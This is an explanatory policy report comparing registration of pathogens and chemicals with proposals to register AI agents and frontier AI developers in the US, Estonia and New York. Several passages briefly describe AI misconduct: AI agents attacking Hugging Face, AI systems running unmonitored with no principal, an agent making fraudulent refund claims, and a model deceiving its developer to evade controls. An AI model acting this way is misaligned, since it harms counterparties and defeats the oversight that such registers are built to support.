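# What Registration of Dangerous Materials Teaches About Registering AI Agents

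## How registration of dangerous materials works

Registration of dangerous materials means that a government requires people who hold certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals or radioactive sources to put themselves and their holdings on an official list. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep plague bacteria must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which two government departments run together. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, countries report on their chemical plants to an international body, whose inspectors visit some of the plants to check the reports. Both schemes have run for more than twenty years, so people who propose something similar for artificial intelligence can study their record.

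Those proposals concern AI agents and frontier models. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, often online, to complete tasks such as booking a flight, writing and running a program, or seeking a refund from a shop. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

People want AI agents and frontier models on record for different reasons. Someone who receives an order, or a flood of requests, from an AI agent may want to know which person or company is behind it and whom to call if it does damage. The worry about frontier models is closer to the one about pathogens. A few organisations hold something that could do widespread harm if misused or stolen, and a government that doesn't know who they are can't inspect or warn them.

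The word "agent" has two meanings in this report. In American law, a select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a government control list, where "agent" has its medical sense of something that causes disease. An AI agent is something that acts on somebody's behalf.

### Register, licence, declaration, identifier

A register is a list of who holds or operates something, with some facts about it. In a land register, for example, the clerk records who owns a house without asking whether the buyer is fit to own one. Some registers check an entry before accepting it, while others rely on self-attestation, which means taking the registrant's word.

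A licence is permission that a person must get before starting an activity, and it can be refused. For example, people may not drive alone on a public road until an examiner has passed them. A declaration is a statement of what a person has, which an official may then check. For example, a traveller tells customs how many bottles are in a suitcase, and the officer decides whether to open it.

An identifier is a code or name that distinguishes one thing from others like it, such as a car's number plate. A passer-by learns nothing about the driver from the plate alone. The plate becomes useful after a crash only because an office keeps a register linking plates to keepers. Even a perfect list of car owners would be little help to a witness if the cars had no plates.

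Real schemes mix these, and their names can mislead. The Select Agent Program calls its process "registration", but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which the government has amended several times, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen without a certificate that officials can refuse or take away. The certificate is effectively a licence, so anyone who cites the program as a precedent for "registering" AI is citing something much stricter than a list.

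### Three laws in six years

In 1995 a court convicted an American microbiologist who had bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, the charge was mail and wire fraud, because the buyer had lied about the reasons for the purchase. Congress was worried at how easy it was to obtain such material legally, and responded in 1996 with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. It required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and to register the places that sent or received them.

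That law covered only shipping, so the rules that took effect in April 1997 did not apply to a laboratory that already had a listed pathogen and never sent it anywhere. Congress closed this gap after the anthrax letters of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people from access to select agents, and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended control from transfer to possession and use. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history dates the resulting rules to 7 February 2003. Laboratories still follow those rules, as amended.

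### A laboratory's way through the program

Suppose a university wants to start work on plague. Its staff first check the list of 63 select agents, which officials review at least every two years. Plague is on it, in the stricter class called Tier 1.

A laboratory then applies to one of two regulators. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handle pathogens that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles those that threaten animals and plants. A laboratory whose pathogens threaten both people and animals or plants may apply to either agency, but not to both. Laboratories that work with plague apply to the CDC, which is the lead agency for most registered organisations. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held registrations, 193 with the CDC as lead agency and 37 with the USDA, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program. Universities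 and colleges made up 36% of the total and state or local government bodies 29%. The rest were companies, federal laboratories and non-profits.

The application form asks about the facility, the select agents it will hold, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms where they will do it. The university must also name a Responsible Official with the authority to make everyone else comply. This person must be physically present at the site, not just available by phone or video, and must make sure that someone inspects every registered room each year and corrects any problems. If the official leaves, the university must tell the regulator immediately, and it can keep working with its select agents only if it appoints a successor whom the government has cleared.

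Then the FBI checks the staff. Everyone who could get hold of the material needs clearance, even a technician who has the freezer key but never uses it. An FBI unit searches electronic records for grounds to bar applicants under the U.S. Code, which excludes, among others, people under indictment for or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally and members of terrorist organisations. Clearance lasts at most three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held it. That year the FBI identified 18 applicants as barred. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

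Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. The certificate covers one physical location, named select agents and specified activities, for up to three years. If the university wants to add a room or change the aim of an experiment, it must first request an amendment. Officials approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed the description of work already on file. Getting a certificate can be slow. Officials had 15 new applications to consider in 2024, including two from 2019. They approved seven, applicants withdrew two, and six were still waiting at the end of the year.

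Once the work begins, the university must be able to show, for every select agent in long-term storage, where it came from, how much arrived, which freezer holds it, who took it out, who put it back and what they used it for. It must also log each entry into the rooms. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) describes how laboratories of this kind manage. They track vials with software and bar codes, have the Responsible Official check the physical stock every quarter, and keep the freezers behind several locked barriers. The paper also gives advice on hiring, including whether a new employee's probation is long enough to show that the person will follow rules.

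Sending a select agent to another laboratory requires prior approval from the CDC or USDA, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. The approval expires after 30 days. The recipient must confirm arrival within two business days and report any package that is more than 48 hours late. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024. About a third came from unregistered places, either as imports or because a clinic or diagnostic laboratory had found a select agent in a sample. A laboratory that finds one this way isn't breaking the law, but it must report the find, generally within seven days, and then transfer the sample to a registered laboratory, destroy it or register.

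Inspectors can also come unannounced. Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024, of which the CDC did 119, the USDA 24, and the two agencies jointly 53. That is fewer than one per registered organisation, even counting visits to new applicants and return visits to the same site.

Between inspections, the program depends on laboratories reporting their own mishaps. They must report a theft, loss or release immediately and follow up in writing within seven days. In 2024, laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, 190 of which came from unregistered laboratories. A "release" includes a needle-stick, a bite from an infected animal or a torn glove as well as an escape from the building, and none of the 273 made anyone ill. Of the nine losses, one laboratory later found its missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as not updating the inventory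 after using up a vial.

A laboratory with serious failings can agree to a supervised plan of corrections. If it doesn't, it has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension or loss of its certificate. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets the maximum civil fine at $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for an organisation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, as is passing one to somebody the sender has reason to think is unregistered. A barred person who has a select agent faces up to ten years.

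The authorities seldom use these powers. In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one case to the USDA's investigators for a possible fine, and notified the FBI of 14 matters, including a trespasser and a suspicious email. Its officials take the small number of compliance problems as a sign that most laboratories follow the rules. They may well be right, but the small number is weak evidence because the same officials decide which failings are serious enough to count.

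### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC is an agreement between states. Each member promises never to make or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, starting from members' declarations. A new member has 30 days to file its first declaration, according to National Authority CWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from the Indian government office that handles the treaty. According to the same office's *Fundamental Provisions*, declarations cover any chemical weapons and related facilities the country has had since 1946, as well as its civilian plants that deal with certain chemicals above set amounts.

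The treaty sorts those chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 holds substances with hardly any, such as sarin. It also includes ricin and saxitoxin, which are select agents too, so an American laboratory that holds either toxin can fall under both regimes. Schedule 3 holds industrial staples such as phosgene, a First World War gas that factories now use to make plastics. A further category covers ordinary plants that make other organic chemicals.

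Companies report to an office of their own government, which compiles the national declaration for the OPCW in The Hague. In Britain that office is part of the energy department, DESNZ, which must send the OPCW detailed declarations on the relevant plant sites every year. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites around the world, including some they have inspected before.

American officials grant a select agent certificate as permission after a review, whereas a CWC declaration is a country's own account of itself. In routine inspections, inspectors compare that account with what they find at the sites the country has named.

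### What officials can learn from a register, and what they can't

A good register lets an official find out who holds something, where it is and which person is responsible for it. When a hurricane is approaching, staff at the Federal Select Agent Program use its database to find the laboratories in the storm's path, then call them to check that their freezers are secure. According to the program's one-page summary, staff contacted 26 organisations about eight storms and other emergencies in 2024, and none needed help.

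The duty to register also makes unregistered possession an offence. In 1995 prosecutors could convict the buyer of the plague vials for lying to a supplier. Today they would need to prove only that the person knowingly had the bacteria and had no registration, not that there was any plan to hurt people. This offence may be more useful to law enforcement than the list itself.

The FBI's search can find a criminal record or an immigration problem, but not a plan that a person with a clean record has told nobody about. For Tier 1 select agents, which 119 of the 230 registered organisations may hold, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the laboratory to judge a person's suitability before giving access, monitor them afterwards, and brief its staff every year on how to spot insider threats. Even those measures are unlikely to catch somebody who gives no sign. An entry also doesn't prove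 that the freezer's contents match the records, as the eight bookkeeping losses of 2024 show on a small scale.

Quantity is even harder to track because bacteria multiply. The detailed inventory rules apply to long-term storage, so an inspector can count the vials in the freezer without learning how much a researcher has grown from one of them this week. The database contains only laboratories that applied to be in it or reported a find. If someone keeps a culture at home without telling anyone, officials have to learn of it from a neighbour, a supplier or a hospital.

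## The case for registering AI agents

Most people who want a register of AI agents have in mind a victim who can't find out whose AI agent did the harm.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) summarize the case for registration: "Parties harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse, leaving a governance gap." Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Their article came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

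The argument depends on who can be made to pay damages. A court can order only a legal person to pay, which means a human being or a body such as a company that can sue and be sued. An AI agent is neither, so a victim has to trace the agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Hadfield and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A malicious person may deliberately hide their involvement, or there may be no principal to find because an AI system is running itself on poorly monitored servers.

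There is little evidence that this already happens. Hadfield and colleagues cite Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large share of web traffic, which reported that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%. Those figures show that there are many AI agents, but not how many are untraceable. Their main example of harm is the cyberattack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced that attack to OpenAI without a register. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that future attacks could be harder to trace.

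That is a prediction, but a plausible one, and it is probably most convincing for small harms. A break-in at a well-known company attracts skilled investigators, but nobody will spend a week reading server logs for a shop that has lost $800. There may soon be many such shops, because 42% of consumers in a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, which Hadfield and colleagues also cite, said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category.

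Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the problem the "legal attribution gap" and think it hurts the owners of AI agents as well as their victims. Existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and that somebody gave it access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to. Ownership is just as unclear when an AI agent produces something valuable. Blycha and colleagues also point out that courts or lawmakers may make deployers pay for harm regardless of fault. Deployers would then want to limit and insure their exposure, and without a practical way to do so, many might not use AI agents at all.

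Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI system as a legal object tied to one or more legal persons, and attaching legal terms that software checks each time the system acts. They also want organisations to admit only registered AI agents. This scheme involves much more than a list of names, and they still list empirical validation as an open question.

### Where the idea came from

Alan Chan, a researcher in AI governance, and colleagues worked out much of this before AI agents were common. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for governments and the public to see what AI agents are doing. A second paper that year, *IDs for AI Systems*, developed the idea of identifiers.

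The practical problems in that second paper are that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that it may be unclear whom to call to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues compared AI systems with aircraft. The ID of a particular Boeing 747 identifies one plane and also leads to information about other planes of the same type. They proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone who deals with that instance can look up information about it. They thought IDs most worthwhile for AI systems that can do a lot, such as move money or contact real people.

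They expected much of the pressure for IDs to come from the people and businesses that deal with AI systems, and they sketched how deployers might implement IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a further paper by Chan, Hadfield and others, describes shared systems that would attribute actions to AI agents and their users and help to remedy harm. A deployer that issues its own IDs also controls the information behind them, which is awkward if someone wants to sue that deployer. The design from the 2026 workshop puts a third party between the two.

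### From an identifier to a name

Under that design, an AI agent first signs up with a registry that is independent of the parties to its transactions. The registry links the agent to a principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code that identifies the agent without revealing whose it is. Hadfield and colleagues, too, compare this code to a licence plate.

The word "pairwise" comes from online login systems. When someone uses one account to sign in to several websites, each site can receive a different code for that person, so the sites can't match their records. Hadfield and colleagues don't explain how this would work for AI agents, but the benefit should be similar. A pharmacy and a bookshop couldn't combine their files to learn what one customer's AI agent had been buying.

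The registry also holds an "agent profile" that lists the AI models the agent runs on, the tests those models or the agent have been through, and the company that provides the agent. The profile names the principal and records what the agent may do and who approved those permissions. Other entries, such as a short description of the agent's goal, depend on the task.

A counterparty (the shop, website or person the AI agent deals with) then decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular items from the profile. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to how people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would expect more identification from an AI agent opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material.

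Principals may not want their names and dealings in a central database, and a leak could expose a great deal. So a neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and release all or part of it only through due process, after an AI agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues also worry that ordinary people would have to keep proving they aren't AI agents, and they want clear rules on who may use the data and why.

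They argue that this needs no new law or government body, because companies could begin with existing standards for proving who authorised an AI agent, limiting its powers and recording what it did. That would make the scheme quick to start, but registration would be voluntary, so fraudsters could stay out. The scheme would work only if enough counterparties refused to deal with AI agents that had no identifier, but shops would lose sales by refusing.

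### A bad refund, traced back

Suppose an AI agent orders twelve used cameras for $9,000 from a small online shop. Because the order is unusually large, the shop's software confirms the agent's identifier and also asks the registry whether the agent may spend that much. The registry replies that the agent's principal has approved purchases of up to $10,000. The shop accepts the order and files the identifier with it, without learning who the customer is.

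The day after the cameras arrive, the AI agent reports that all twelve are broken. The shop gives refunds before inspecting returns, so it returns the money, but it never gets the cameras back. The principal may be dishonest, or the AI agent may have been told to keep costs down and found a way to do so that its principal never imagined.

The shop's owner writes to the registry and quotes the identifier. The registry can confirm that it issued the identifier, but the principal's name is in escrow. The owner goes to court with the order, the delivery record and the refund. A judge decides the owner has a case and orders the escrow holder to release the principal's name and the record of what the AI agent had permission to do. The AI agent's dealings with other shops stay sealed. The principal is a trading company two states away, and the owner sues it.

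The permission record could matter as much as the name. If the company had approved only $500 and the shop hadn't checked, the company could argue that the shop should have. If the company had forbidden refund claims, the dispute might shift to the firm that supplied the AI agent, which is also listed in the profile.

The trail would still fail if the shop had accepted an order with no identifier, or if the name in escrow were false. It would also fail in practice when the loss is small, because a court application can cost more than a single camera. Small losses are the least likely to be traced by other means, so the privacy protection in this design may shut out the victims who most need a register. Hadfield and colleagues don't propose a cheaper route for them.

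### Registration in exchange for access

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants a register of AI agents mainly to promote competition. His Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, would give people the right to have an AI agent of their choice manage their accounts, purchases and posts on large platforms. A large platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to open an interface to outside AI agents on fair terms and couldn't keep the best access for their own agents. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, links the bill to one Warner first introduced in 2019 to make it easier to switch between online services.

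Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft's registration rules apply to providers, the companies that offer AI agents to consumers. A provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before any of its AI agents uses a platform's interface. The FTC may allow registration by self-attestation. The FTC, or a certifier it recognises, must then evaluate the registration within 180 days.

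The draft has no rule on what an AI agent may do while the evaluation is pending. If a self-attested registration takes effect immediately, a provider's AI agents could work in people's accounts for six months before anyone examines the provider. By contrast, a university must be inspected before it can work with plague.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software, such as "This Is Your Digital Life". The developer of this personality quiz gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation alone would probably not have stopped the app, because a developer willing to mislead users and a platform can mislead the FTC too. The evaluation might have, if it covered what the app did with the data.

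A registered provider takes on duties to its users. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls the standard "fiduciary-like", meaning close to what a trustee owes a client, because these AI agents may have access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards. Under the draft, an AI agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. It may not hand its authority to another AI system without the user's specific permission. No contract can waive these duties.

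Private certifiers could do much of the checking. A certifier would publish standards at least as strict as the draft's duties and assess providers regularly. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though the FTC or an opponent could rebut that presumption with evidence. The FTC couldn't recognise a certifier that one provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. A certifier could still get all its revenue from providers' fees, which would give it a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

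The FTC could cancel a provider's registration if the provider or its AI agents breach its duties. It could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Platforms could refuse the AI agents of unregistered providers, and any AI agent that repeatedly helps with fraud. They could also refuse an AI agent on security grounds, but they would then have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, a figure the draft brackets as provisional. The provider could appeal.

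The U.S. Senate record of S. 5051 has the same title and stated purpose as the June draft. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published the day he introduced the bill, lists the same main parts: access to platforms, duties to users, technical standards and an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents". Neither document suggests that Warner changed how registration works, but neither covers individual clauses, so the 180-day and 14-day figures are from the draft.

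That phrase from the announcement is a little misleading. The draft requires providers to register, so a company with a million AI agents in use could be a single entry. A platform would need some other way to tell which AI agent it was dealing with, and the draft requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for verifying an AI agent's identity and registration status. "Provider" also includes a person who runs an AI agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist who writes a small program to reorder groceries from a large platform would have to register with the FTC.

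The draft offers the camera shop very little. It allows complaints from users, platforms and AI agents, though "AI agents" is presumably a slip, since the summary from Warner's office lists providers instead. A business cheated by an AI agent isn't on the list unless it is a user of the platform. The draft does set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes by AI agents.

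### Estonia's codes

Estonians already use state-backed digital identities to sign documents and deal with public offices. On 17 June 2026 an advisory board, with the backing of Prime Minister Kristen Michal, agreed that the country would create "AI ID codes". The government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), focuses more on the difficulties of people who use agents than on those of people harmed by them. People who want an AI assistant to handle some paperwork may have to give it access to all their data and services. With a code, they could limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, or spending up to a fixed amount. Michal wanted people to be able to tell whom an AI agent represents, what it may do and who must answer for it.

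Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that Estonia's plan to create digital IDs for AI agents was modest. He said it would extend to them the system through which Estonians already delegate authority to one another, without giving them new rights or legal personhood. Bloomberg had reported it as a plan to give bots legal rights. Five days after the announcement, a government spokesperson told the news agency EFE that much remained to be done before anyone could issue a first code, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

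In October the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, sent a draft law to other public bodies and allowed 12 days for comments, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The first version of the plan had let both people and companies register several AI agents each. Under the new version, described in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), only individuals could register at first, with one AI agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would link each code to a person, so that authorities could check whom an AI agent was acting for.

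The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, objected that registration doesn't make an AI agent secure. Anyone can copy a registration code and present it, just as a thief can put a copied number plate on another car. Estonians prove their identity with an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, and Ansper wanted AI agents to have a comparably strong way to prove who they are and to sign. If people gave broad authority to weakly protected agents, Estonia's overall security could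 fall.

Vahtras replied that the codes wouldn't give AI agents identities of their own, and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This answers the headlines about robot rights better than it answers Ansper, because a bank that sees a code still needs to know that the sender is the registered AI agent. Vahtras had also defended state regulation with the example of people who give an AI agent their credit card details to buy a flight, but registering the agent wouldn't stop them from doing that.

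Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that it amends the Public Information Act and lets people register a code for software that acts for them. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), the bill is meant to show whether a person or their AI agent took an action, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, under control and tied to a particular person. Supporters called it bold and critics called it a PR stunt. Government bills in Estonia need parliament's approval to become law.

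A code and a register could tie an agent to a person. Safety and control depend on the strong authentication that Ansper asked for and on the spending and access limits that Michal promised in June. Some of that may come from Reason Reserve, a separate project of the Estonian Information System Authority. Its *Reason Reserve / Aruait* page covers how public services can verify an AI agent's authority and trace its actions.

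### Company law as a model

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, proposes a tiered regime for AI agents modelled on corporate law. A small private company usually files a few pages a year, whereas one that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts. Under a similar system, a shopping assistant would have to register little more than a name and address, and an AI agent that manages other people's savings would have to register far more. Registering a company also protects its owners, who generally don't have to pay its debts themselves.

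Some politicians want to take the comparison further. Hadfield and colleagues mention President Javier Milei's bill before Argentina's Congress for companies owned by people and run by AI agents. A proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". A counterparty could then sue the AI-run company directly, but a principal could also put a risky AI agent into such a company, leave it with no money and avoid paying damages. Hadfield and colleagues raise this danger and doubt that legal personhood is necessary, because existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for what their AI agents do. Registration only has to identify the responsible person or company.

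### What each register would do

The proposals differ in whom they register and in what happens to those who remain unregistered. The first row shows the Select Agent Program for comparison.

| Scheme | Who registers | What the register holds | Who may look | What non-registrants lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Laboratories | Pathogens and toxins, rooms, staff, type of work | Officials | The right to possess the material; they risk prison |
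| Hadfield and colleagues | Each AI agent, tied to a principal | Identifier, principal, models used, permissions | Counterparties, for the items they may query; courts, for the rest | Business with any counterparty that insists on an identifier |
| Draft AI AGENT Act | Providers, including people who run their own AI agent | The provider's registration, on terms that the FTC sets | The FTC; platforms can check status | Guaranteed access to large platforms |
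| Estonia's narrowed plan | Individuals, one AI agent each | A code linked to a person | Authorities | An official way to show that the AI agent acted and they didn't |

Only Warner's bill would impose a definite commercial loss for not registering. A company that sells a shopping assistant needs access to the biggest shops, so it has a good reason to register, and platforms have a good reason to check. An AI agent that breaks into servers or floods a small forum with requests doesn't need a platform's interface, so it would lose nothing by not registering.

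Hadfield and colleagues' scheme could protect the small forum only if the forum asks every visitor for an identifier and turns away those without one. In Estonia, a user who skips the code can still give an AI agent their own login. The agent would then look like an ordinary customer to the service, which would have no reason to consult the register.

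## The case for registering frontier models and their developers

An AI agent that avoids every register still runs on a model that somebody trained. There may soon be millions of AI agents, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. Some lawyers and researchers therefore want governments to register those companies, or their models, first.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. This approach has practical appeal because the developer usually stays the same. Officials who regulate uses have to oversee one model in hospitals, banks and schools, and officials who regulate models have to start again at every release.

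Developers are also harder to hide than laboratories. A person can keep plague in a home freezer, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre. The finished model is easier to hide because it is a file, and a register of developers won't list a thief who copies it.

### The 2023 proposal

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them. They pointed out that companies, securities brokers, firms that handle nuclear material and laboratories with dangerous pathogens already have to register. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2026 workshop article on AI agents, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

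They proposed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, based on size and capabilities. Developers of models above it would have to tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. The registry could sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

Proponents saw registration as a way to enforce existing laws. Export controls and bans on biological weapons apply to AI companies too, but officials can't do much to enforce them without knowing who has a powerful model. Officials would also learn about the technology by running the registry, and could then write better rules if any were needed.

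The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, which binds customers as well as developers. Penalties for deceptive or inadequate disclosure would include removal from the registry. Together, these rules would let officials take a model off the market, which they couldn't do if the registry were only a list. This power is narrower than the one American officials have over plague laboratories, because it depends on whether the paperwork is honest and complete rather than whether the work is safe.

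### What an entry would hold

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, works out the details. It proposes that developers register each qualifying model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year.

An entry would cover:

- the developer, and whether the model is open source
- the model's size and general design, the computing power behind it and the hardware used
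- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security protecting the model
- the model's purpose in a few plain sentences, and any major other uses the developer had found
- the results of any safety or capability tests
- how the developer monitors the model after release

Suppose a phone maker wants to build a chatbot into its next phone. It looks the model up on a public portal, which shows only that the developer has registered it. Approved officials hold the rest, because test results could help someone misuse the model and the locations of data centres could help someone attack them. The phone maker faces a fine if it doesn't check and the model is unregistered. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the duty of American pharmacies to verify that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. They expected this duty to work better than fining developers because the government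 would need fewer auditors, but they kept those fines as a backup.

Developers would have to share the results of any tests they had run, but they would not have to run any particular test, because the proposal treats the tests of 2024 as too immature to make compulsory. As an awkward side effect, a developer that tests less would have fewer bad results to report.

The paper cites the Select Agent Program as a precedent and notes its inspections and background checks. The registry it proposes would have no inspections, background checks, licences or mandatory standards, and officials would mostly rely on what developers told them.

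McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures it could later support, including licences, audits, limits on who may use the strongest models and compulsory off switches. These positions are compatible, since a government could run the registry for years without adding any of these measures. Developers may still be suspicious.

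Similarly, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues noted that no existing model had reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the states have since taken the lead.

### New York's list of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. Large developers have until the law takes effect to register. DIGIT, an office within the state's financial regulator, runs the portal.

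The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later adjustments. Only "large" frontier developers register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Whether computing power and revenue are good thresholds is disputed. New York universities are exempt for academic research, but universities in the Select Agent Program are not.

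A company registers by filing a disclosure statement, under rules reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. It gives every name it does business under, its main address and its New York offices. If it is privately held, it lists everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years. If it trades on a stock exchange, it lists only owners of 50% or more. It also names three contacts for officials. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and pay a share of the state's oversight costs.

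None of the listed items is about a model, though DIGIT may ask for more. From them, an official can learn who owns the company and whom to call, but not how many models it has or what they can do. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details.

Information about models reaches the state and the public by other routes. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses and a summary of the risk assessment. Every three months, unless it agrees another schedule with DIGIT, it must send the office a confidential summary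 of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries may be the most valuable disclosure, because outsiders have almost no other way to learn about a model that a company hasn't released.

New York requires all frontier developers, large or not, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The definition is narrow enough that stealing a copy of a frontier model does not count unless the theft results in death or injury. An American laboratory that loses a vial of plague has to report it immediately, even if nobody is hurt. The cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the attack did catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way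 that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When a large developer misses an incident report or breaks its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists those fines alongside the duty to register, but the act sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. A company just above the revenue threshold that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of its revenue. The attorney general might argue that an unfiled statement is also a document the company failed to transmit, and seek the larger fine.

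The act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This resembles a licence requirement, except that the filing rules set no test of safety or fitness and no inspector visits first. A company complies with the filing rules by filling in the form truthfully and paying its share.

New York is still hiring the people who will read these filings. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that DIGIT had just made its first full-time appointment, though staff from the financial regulator were already working on the law. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. A new $55 million centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

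### California and Illinois

California moved first with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. California also uses the $500 million threshold. The main differences are that California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, has them report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and does not require them to register.

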